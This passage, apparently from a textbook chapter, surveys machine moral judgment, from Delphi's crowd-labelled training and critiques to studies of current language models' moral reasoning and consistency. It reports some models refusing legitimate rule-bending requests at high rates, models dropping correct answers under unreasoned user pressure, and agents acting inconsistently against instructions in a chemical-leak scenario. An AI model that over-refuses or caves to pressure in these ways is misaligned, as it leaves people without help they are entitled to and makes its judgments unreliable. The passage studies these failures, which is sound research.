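| Dataset | Examples | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations and rules of thumb about them |
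| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Moral and immoral acts in short stories |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Whether social media posts were offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short, clear-cut scenarios |

The total overstates how many verdicts people gave, because a program generated some of the entries. It reversed rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make false statements ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") and added both to the collection. It also reworded situations as questions and varied the grammar and punctuation.

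Delphi started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Some of Delphi's makers had already helped train a version of T5 to answer questions that require common sense. Moral judgments often require it too. For example, understanding why nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin takes some knowledge of electricity. Jiang and colleagues then trained this version on the Norm Bank for about three days.

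Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, explain what such training can achieve at best. The network gives each possible verdict j on a situation s a probability, p(j | s), and the usual training method minimises the total of −log p(j | s) over all the examples. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators call an act wrong and 30 call it acceptable. If the network gives "wrong" a probability of p, its average penalty is:

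−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.7. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce a poll of its annotators, and Talat and colleagues point out that it can't be expected to do more than mimic those people at that time. If the system prints only the most likely verdict, a 70–30 split looks the same as a 99–1 split.

### Questions, answers and scores

When a user typed a statement, Delphi returned agreement or disagreement with a short explanation. Its reply to "women cannot be scientists", for example, was "no, women can". It classified descriptions of acts as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and added a phrase such as "it's rude". An early version also compared pairs of acts, and ranked "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". Talat and colleagues note that the first phrase could mean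 that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples it had not seen in training. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, scored 60.2% with no examples in its instructions and 82.8% with some. GPT-4 scored 79.5% with no examples.

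The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on over a million examples from the same collection and in the same format. Some of the gap may reflect the systems' different exposure to this crowd's habits. More surprisingly, training on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,700, was enough for 86.9% accuracy. This supports the idea that the verdicts follow a learnable pattern, though T5 had probably learned much of it from ordinary text.

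The automatic scoring was also coarse. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 answer phrases into positive and negative, and counted discretionary acts as positive. "It's bad", "it's rude" and "you shouldn't" all counted as the same answer, so we can't tell from these scores whether Delphi separates badness judgments from norm judgments.

Delphi did less well on the stricter groups in ETHICS. After 100 practice examples for each task, it got 55.6% of the justice groups completely right, against 47.6% for the common-sense model it was built on. If a model were right on 86% of single cases and its errors were independent, it would get about the same share of groups of four completely right (0.86⁴ is 0.55). A model can therefore score respectably on single cases and still make frequent mistakes when the details change.

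### Small changes of context

Jiang and colleagues were most interested in how such changes affected Delphi's answers. Its answer to "killing a bear" was "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changed the answer to "it's okay", while adding "to please a child" left it at "it's wrong". Delphi still classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child as wrong. Dancy had this kind of case in mind, in which one fact counts for more or less depending on the others, and a learned function can easily represent that dependence.

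To test this more systematically, the researchers wrote 259 situations with added context. Whenever the context made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's moved in the same direction. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%. Examples with context also mattered in training. A small network that learned from a mixture of simple and complex situations reached 89.7% accuracy, while one that learned from seven times as many simple situations reached 87.1%.

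Delphi performed badly on other changes of context. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that it performed poorly on illegal acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that it rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as "okay", and as "wasteful" only when the sum was $15 billion. Even one example that Jiang and colleagues present as a success is doubtful. Delphi's answer to mixing bleach with ammonia "for an experiment" was "it's okay", although the mixture gives off a poisonous gas.

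Delphi made its worst errors on terrible acts with an attractive purpose, such as committing genocide if it creates jobs. It seems to have learned that a good purpose often excuses an act, but not how much it can excuse. The Norm Bank contained few such cases, presumably because nobody needs to ask about them. McDowell predicted that a written moral code would be applied to cases its writers hadn't foreseen, and this evidently happens with a learned function too.

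### A website that answered everyone

The Allen Institute put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. Visitors soon found ways to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and shared those answers on social media. According to Carnegie Council, the site added a disclaimer within days and shortly afterwards required visitors to accept a set of terms before asking anything. People nevertheless sent it more than four million queries.

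Jiang and colleagues had described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people think without claiming that they are right. But someone who types in an act and reads "it's wrong" has received a moral verdict, whatever the makers intended. Talat and colleagues argue that giving such verdicts is prescriptive and reinforces the norms behind them, so they thought that fixing individual answers would not solve the problem.

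Talat and colleagues also think that averaging is the wrong way to reach a moral verdict. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, because the ox has an actual weight and the errors cancel out. A moral verdict can't be checked by measurement, and they point out that majorities in parts of Europe support discrimination against Roma people. Like Kenward and Sinclair, they fear that relying on a machine's verdicts will cut off the debate that changes such attitudes. They add that nobody can hold Delphi responsible for its answers.

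Much of the critique concerns the data. The situations came largely from Reddit, particularly a section where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Workers paid to do small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then judged short descriptions of these situations. A description such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is stealing, from whom and with what result, and nobody knows in advance which missing fact would matter.

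Some of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral. It answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee, both for Mormons and for pregnant women. In their journal article, Jiang and colleagues defend including many kinds of norm by citing researchers, including Kelly and Stich, who deny that there is a clear line between morals and conventions. That defence is fair for manners, but it doesn't cover the allergy verdict, because an allergy is neither a moral matter nor a convention.

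### What the makers changed

Jiang and colleagues reply partly by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed that philosophers could find moral principles by collecting people's judgments about many cases and looking for what they had in common. He later argued that theory must "work from both ends", using principles to correct people's judgments as well as judgments to correct principles. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the first half of this method, working from judgments to principles. They say that starting from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing principles would.

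However, Rawls in 1951 wanted only the judgments of reasonable, well-informed and sympathetic people who had looked into the facts and felt sure of their answer. Crowd workers who label a sentence fragment can't meet this standard, because they have no facts to look into.

The 2025 article describes the system more modestly than the first version did. The original aim was to capture moral implications "appropriate to our current social and ethical climate". The 2025 article says that Delphi predicts the judgments of US participants, most of them educated and white, and that the researchers don't necessarily endorse those judgments. It adds that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. Talat and colleagues had complained that only computer scientists had worked on the project. A philosopher, Regina Rini, helped write the 2025 article, as did Sydney Levine, who led the research on universalisation.

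The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about the facts, since many people in North Korea, for example, don't have these rights in practice.

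To reduce the prejudice, the researchers had crowd workers correct the answers to about 78,000 queries from the website. Many of these queries were about race, gender or other identities. Delphi+, trained with these corrections, disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements. The crowd still supplied the verdicts, but the researchers had decided what to ask about and which answers counted as mistakes. A system that only described people's views would have to report their prejudices accurately, so the researchers were already prescribing moral views when they had those prejudices corrected.

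A second system, Delphi-Hybrid, does this openly. It collects Delphi's verdicts on an act, on rewordings of it and on its parts, then adds verdicts from written rules against things like killing and deception, which the researchers took from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Where the verdicts conflict, the program decides which to keep by maximising:

total weight of the verdicts kept + number of conflicts removed

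Dropping either of two conflicting verdicts removes the conflict. Suppose Delphi accepts "genocide if it creates jobs", a verdict on the whole act with a weight of 3. Delphi also rejects "genocide" alone, and four applications of the rules reject the act. These five verdicts each have a weight of 1 and conflict with the first. Keeping all six scores 8, the sum of their weights, because no conflict is removed. Dropping the first scores 10, with 5 for the verdicts kept and 5 for the conflicts removed, so the program rejects the act.

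Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally serious queries from the website and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Unlike Delphi, it also lets people see and change the rule or verdict that led to an answer. Jiang and colleagues say that they could have used rules other than Gert's, so someone has to choose which rules the system uses.

### Saying whose judgments they are

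Talat and colleagues accept that a model like Delphi might be useful for measuring what a population thinks, if researchers checked it against ordinary surveys. They object to the form of its answers. "It's wrong" is a verdict, while "about 70% of the American crowd workers we asked would call this wrong" is a prediction that anyone can test with a poll. A reader can believe the prediction and still think the crowd workers are mistaken. The gap between describing and prescribing therefore doesn't rule out a system that says whose judgments it predicts and how much those people disagree.

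Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, keep people's disagreement in their model. They collected judgments of 300 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from 101 people, who could blame the person acting, support them or stay neutral. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% blamed the farmer, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. The program groups scenarios about the same act by how people's answers were distributed, then looks for facts that the scenarios in each group share, such as an armed attacker. Its predictions matched the most common human answer about 60% of the time, while open language models asked directly matched it about 30% of the time.

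Those three percentages match 3, 4 and 10 people out of 17, so a few different participants could have changed the result. A description of the people whose judgments a model follows should include their number as well as who they were.

Labels don't help when no person reads the answer. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to steer a program that writes short stories. At each step the program proposed five possible sentences, and Delphi scored the story with each one added, subtracting the probability of a negative verdict from that of a positive one. The program usually kept the sentence with the highest score. The crowd's verdicts therefore shaped the story, although the crowd had never agreed to that and the reader couldn't see it. This may be harmless in a short story, but a lender could use the same method to decide who gets a loan. Anyone who uses such a model to make decisions has chosen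 to treat the crowd's views as a standard, and should have to defend that choice.

General-purpose language models have since taken over Delphi's task. Jiang and colleagues note that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, devote part of a chapter to the moral judgment and behaviour of such models. It is harder to say whose judgments these models follow than it was for Delphi, whose judgments came from a few named datasets, some of which recorded who the annotators were. Chatbots learn from the writing of countless people who weren't answering a moral question, and then from raters whom the company may never describe.

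## Present language models: what their moral judgments show

Delphi only gave moral verdicts, but chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also write code and summarise reports, and they learn to make moral judgments in the same training as these other skills. Companies also use these models as agents that take actions such as sending messages or operating equipment, so a bad judgment can do damage before anyone reads it. Researchers disagree about how good the judgments are, partly because they disagree about what would count as evidence.

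### Text, raters and written principles

Language models get most of their moral knowledge from learning to predict text. To predict how people will reply to someone who has read his sister's diary, a model has to learn a lot about what people condemn. But people also write cruel and foolish things, and a model trained only to predict text can produce those too.

Developers train language models further on human preferences, using a reward function based on raters' choices between answers. The data don't include the raters' reasons, so nobody can inspect them.

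In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added written principles, in a method it calls Constitutional AI. The original method had two stages:

1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better. These choices take the place of human raters' choices about which answer is less harmful.

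The principles are written in ordinary English, so anyone can read them and object to them, as they could with a definition. But their effect depends on how a trained network applies them, and that is as hard to inspect as any other learned function.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recounts that Anthropic replaced its early list of principles with a much longer document. He thinks agents will face too many kinds of situation for any list of rules to cover, which is close to what McDowell said about moral codes. Anthropic's document also deliberately departs from ordinary morality. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, its standards of honesty are "substantially higher" than those people usually expect of each other. A model that follows it will disagree with many people about polite lies, and counting that disagreement as an error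 in a survey would be a mistake.

Companies' choices lead their models to behave differently. The Decoder describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas by Benedict Brady. In one, a sales manager demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of the requests that would have violated a duty, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Three models, all from companies whose models were being tested, scored the answers by majority vote, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

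A model can be wrong to refuse to help someone get round a rule. The rule may no longer serve its purpose, as when a customer who drops a spoon has to queue again for another. Lazar and his co-workers asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and also made requests that a model should refuse. The GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, and Grok rarely refused either. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better.

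Users can also write principles into their own instructions, but models follow these unevenly. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) describes research in which Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim gave models trolley problems and similar dilemmas. GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. The later o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two approaches when told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human participants.

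### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable moral answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant features of the case. They worry that a language model may perform well without being competent, just as a student who has memorised the answers to old exam papers may get full marks without understanding the subject.

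Mikhail's defenders used Chomsky's version of the distinction between competence and performance to excuse people's mistakes, since someone can know a rule and still misapply it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often infer a person's competence from good performance, but that a language model's good answers don't show that it has the understanding that would normally produce them.

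Language models are trained on the published trolley cases and decades of commentary, so a sensible answer about the footbridge case may only reproduce what philosophers have written. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The remedy is to write cases that no model has seen, and that a model would answer badly if it were only predicting what people want to hear. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, mentions an example from Haas and colleagues that involves artificial insemination and unusually complicated family relationships.

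They also propose changing one feature of a case at a time. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should therefore change with the party but not with the day. Both kinds of change need testing, because a model that judged every lie wrong would pass the test about the day, and a model that changed its verdict with every new detail would pass the one about the party.

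This test works when everybody agrees which features are relevant, but people disagree about the footbridge case. If a model approves of a death as a side effect but not as a means, a follower of Aquinas will say that it is responding to a relevant feature, while a utilitarian will say that an irrelevant one has misled it. The test can therefore establish competence in easy cases, but in hard ones the examiners have to assume a moral theory, which they were trying to avoid.

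The last difficulty Haas and colleagues raise is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures, and a model can argue for many incompatible positions. Freire and colleagues consider this the most serious problem, because there may be no single moral standpoint in the model to test. They also describe a stronger sense of moral competence, which includes concern for others and responsibility for one's actions, and deny that current models have it. They may well be right, but a hospital choosing software needs to know whether it is competent in the weaker sense, which experiments can test.

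In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish two tasks. The first is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability that members of a population π will give judgment j on question q, as Delphi did for American crowd workers. The second is to take a moral theory, find the features of the case that matter under it, and derive a verdict. A model could do one well and the other badly. Two people who care equally about harm can still disagree about the footbridge case if one adds up the harms and the other refuses to use anyone as a means. A questionnaire about how much a model "cares" about harm therefore can't show whether it can apply a principle.

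### Readers often prefer the machine

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by asking whether an interrogator could tell it from a person. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues applied a modified version of this test to moral judgment. They showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When asked to guess the source, they did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the test in Turing's sense, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

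In 2025 Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues found that people rated a language model's moral advice at least as highly as advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. Gray also proposed that people see a victim in every act they judge wrong.

These results show that people like the advice. They are weaker evidence that the advice is good, because developers train models to give answers that raters prefer. Lazar, who thinks well of the models, also warns that length and style can sway such ratings.

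*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) broke moral reasoning into parts instead of asking for one overall impression. People and models wrote analyses of twelve cases, naming the relevant facts, connecting them to reasons and arguing for a conclusion. Judges who didn't know who had written each analysis rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the human ones. When the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail, the models tended to do worse relative to people.

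A single piece of advice can also hide disagreement among the people who might have given it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models agreed with people where people largely agreed with each other. Where people were divided, the models failed to reproduce the range of views and drew on a narrower set of values. Prompting the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. People are more likely to ask for help with hard dilemmas than with easy ones, so the models are worst at representing people's views where people most want advice.

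### Marking against the philosophers

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test. Professional philosophers wrote a rubric for each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, listing the criteria a good analysis should meet and giving each a weight. Another model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. Leading models usually scored between 60% and 75%.

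In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that those scores underrate the models. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had to write an analysis, which normally leaves some of that out. For a fairer comparison, Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics these covered.

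| Model | Score of the model's free answers | Share of the philosophers' rubrics covered by the model's own rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models evidently know most of what philosophers consider relevant. But the last two rows are awkward for Zhu and Lazar's more optimistic conclusions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, yet the two are 18 points apart on the free answers. If writing rubrics measured moral reasoning, Llama would be the slightly better reasoner, which is hard to believe. More likely, it is easy to list many sensible considerations, and the small models fall behind when they have to select from them and reach a conclusion.

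Zhu and Lazar also found 2.26 times as many points that appeared only in the models' rubrics as points that appeared only in the philosophers'. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about how an analysis should proceed, such as giving a balanced account of the dilemma or suggesting practical steps. The philosophers may have thought these too obvious to write down.

Their best argument concerns how the philosophers worded the criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the 11,450 criteria as too specific and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria do seem to have been too strict, for example by requiring an answer to make two points at once. However, more general criteria are easier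 to meet, and models decided which criteria to change. After the change, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.

Nobody gave philosophers the models' task, so the models' scores are hard to judge. They would look impressive if philosophers' free-form answers also scored about 70%, but poor if those answers scored 95%. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge this, and also that their results don't show whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists. Kierans and colleagues make the related criticism that an answer on MoReBench can mention a consideration without using it.

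### When only the wording changes

If a model based its moral recommendations on the relevant considerations, rewording a question without changing its meaning would not affect them. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They found that both showed omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than the same harm from failing to act, but that it was stronger in the models. The models' decisions also depended on how the researchers phrased a yes-or-no question. A model that leans towards "no" will advise against reporting a colleague if asked "Should I report her?" and in favour of it if asked "Should I keep quiet?"

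Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't stand, which is a reason to be careful with studies that present Moral Machine accidents to models in only one format.

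User pressure that comes without a reason is another irrelevant influence. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions from ETHICS, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan infer that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

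A simpler explanation is that the models' first answers had nothing to do with the official ones, in which case we would expect them to change their answers under pressure equally often in both directions. Before any pressure, they got only 50.3% of the moral questions right, about what chance would give. The low score is surprising, because Delphi, an older system, did far better than chance on the justice cases in ETHICS after a little training. The format may have confused the models. They were also fairly old, with GPT-4o among the strongest.

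### Agents under pressure of time

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models as agents. In one of three scenarios, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. In the other two, an agent must decide whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and whether to tell a customer directly how a bank uses his data. Either choice is defensible, so the researchers marked the models only on whether their choices made sense together.

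They set four conditions:

- The decision should stay the same when only the wording changes.
- As the stakes rise, the decision may change once but shouldn't go back and forth. An agent that stops small and very large leaks but ignores medium ones fails.
- The agent should decide the same way each time it meets the same case.
- If everyone affected prefers an option and everyone in authority permits it, the agent should choose it.

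The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings at five levels of severity and ran each combination 100 times. Some variation between wordings will occur by chance, so they subtract it. If p is the average rate at which the agent acts and s² is the variance of the rates across the five wordings, the variation due to wording is:

s² − p(1 − p)/100

Suppose an agent acts in 10% of runs under three of the wordings and in 90% under the other two. Then p is 0.42 and s² is 0.192. Chance accounts for only 0.002 of that, so nearly all of the variation comes from the wording.

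In one of the worst results, changing only the wording at one level of severity moved the rate by 99 percentage points, so an agent almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. No model met the conditions across all three scenarios, and doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another.

Part of this is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers chose cases in which both options were defensible, and a trivial detail can tip a close decision. But an agent that gives nearly the same answer every time under each wording doesn't seem to be treating the decision as close. The third condition is more doubtful, because people who choose between equally deserving kidney patients often want to toss a coin, and an agent that did so would fail the condition despite choosing fairly.

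Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing that anyone can align with human values. Three scenarios can't support so general a claim, but they do show that a developer who tests an agent on one wording of a case learns very little about how it will act under another.

A larger experiment by Lazar and his co-workers seems to contradict these results. They gave models 1,000 cases, added distracting detail or unrelated conversation, and found that the models still picked out the same morally relevant facts. In earlier work by other researchers, adding emotional distractions to moral cases shifted models' judgments by more than 30%. These findings can both be right, because a model may list the right facts about the chemical leak under every wording but close the valve under only some of them. Lazar distinguishes understanding reasons from acting on them, and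 says that his team has worked mostly on the first.

### Can a model rank wrongs?

If a model weighs moral considerations against each other, its judgments of which wrongs are worse should be transitive, without cycles like the one among the three road accidents. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are.

The researchers used seven kinds of wrong based on moral foundations theory: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting someone's liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, and violating something sacred. They gave each model one-sentence descriptions of two wrongs and asked which was morally worse. The seven kinds make 21 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models, or 60 sets in all.

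They read the model's probability of answering "1" or "2" directly, instead of asking many times and counting. They then applied three standards. The weakest requires a single ordering of the seven wrongs such that the model favours the worse one in every pair with a probability of at least 50%. A stricter one raises this to 90%. The last allows the model to switch between several orderings, provided each is consistent. Among other things, it requires that for any three wrongs x, y and z:

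P(x worse than y) + P(y worse than z) − P(x worse than z) ≤ 1

Of the 60 sets, 36 met the weakest standard, 8 met the 90% standard, and 13 were compatible with a mixture of orderings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the weakest standard and 6 meeting the 90% standard.

The result of 36 out of 60 is much better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues present it as partial and unstable structure. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to choose one wrong from each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them form a single ordering. A model that chose at random would produce one about once in 416 sets. The models' choices therefore have a good deal of structure, but it needn't be moral. If the questions always listed the wrongs in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first description would also produce a single ordering.

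Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad, and the rest of the ranking nearly reversed. But a comparison counts as changed if even one of its 21 choices differs, so the figure of 26 exaggerates the typical change. If the reversal altered each choice independently with a probability of about 9%, we would expect about 26 of the 30 comparisons to change.

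Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ordering, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
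| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second set, this cycle is reversed. The averages form an ordering from A to C that appears in neither set.

Whether such an average is misleading depends on how it is used. A developer could build a system that always asks the model in both orders and acts on the average, which would make the average the system's judgment. But a system deciding a single case can't average over six levels of severity, so a ranking that appears only after that averaging doesn't describe any decision the model makes.

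The test has other limits. Human raters judged physical harms more severe than disloyal acts at every level, so physical harms may have ranked highest because of their severity, not because of the kind of wrong they are. The prompt described the situations as ones that people might think "morally wrong (or bad)", which combines two judgments that people make differently. Most importantly, all five models answered without reasoning first, because the researchers needed the probability of the first word. Claude wasn't included because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities.

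### Would people pass?

People can at least rank wrongs when researchers test them in a similar way. Regenwetter and colleagues, whose method Wasson and colleagues adapted, found that people's moral judgments were transitive, and that most participants put physical harm first and disloyalty last. In 2022 Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues reported results from a harder task, a dilemma in which participants could choose a compromise between sacrificing nobody and saving as many lives as possible. The researchers varied how many people would have to die for each life saved, and found that participants' judgments were still consistent, in that they largely respected the axioms of rational choice.

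Comparing people with models is difficult because a person's probability of choosing one option can't be observed directly. Researchers have to estimate it by pooling answers, as Regenwetter and colleagues did. Four of the five models also look consistent when their answers are pooled, and people's rankings might prove less stable if someone could test them one set at a time.

The standards are also stricter for a machine than for a person. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to x being worse than y and to y being worse than z, but 0.99 to x being worse than z. The sum in the formula is then 1.01, so the model fails. A person with the same probabilities would judge x worse than z nearly every time, and no experiment of ordinary length would distinguish this from certainty.

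Presentation also affects people's moral judgments, as the order effects among philosophers show. Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether such effects are generally larger in models. Cheung and her colleagues tested people and models for omission bias, and the models showed a stronger bias. Libert and colleagues had no human baseline, so we don't know how many engineers would close the valve under one wording and leave it open under another.

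Lazar considers the objection that researchers hold AI to a standard people rarely meet. He replies that other people and institutions keep our inconsistencies in check. A judge has to give reasons and can face an appeal, and a friend may notice that you are condemning something you excused last week. He also thinks human limits shouldn't set the limit for machines.

In a test by Lazar's own team, even the best models were not fully coherent. The team wrote 100 series of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before, and compared every statement with 30 others. A coherent model should favour each statement at least as often as the worse ones in its series. A base model, which had only learned to predict text, scored 10%, while the best models scored between 70% and 80%. The models were less coherent on topics far from those their developers seem to have trained them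 on. Lazar suspects that further training gives a model a consistent character only on topics close to its training examples, but his team hasn't yet tested this.

Another reason to ask more of a model than of a person is that the model's errors repeat wherever it is used. When a thousand doctors judge inconsistently, their mistakes partly cancel out, and their colleagues can catch some of them. If a thousand hospitals use the same model with the same form, every patient is subject to the same bias. The hospitals could put each case to the model in several wordings and orders, and send it to a person whenever the answers disagree. This would take more computing time and would miss any bias that appears in every version, but it would keep treatment decisions from depending on the form's layout.
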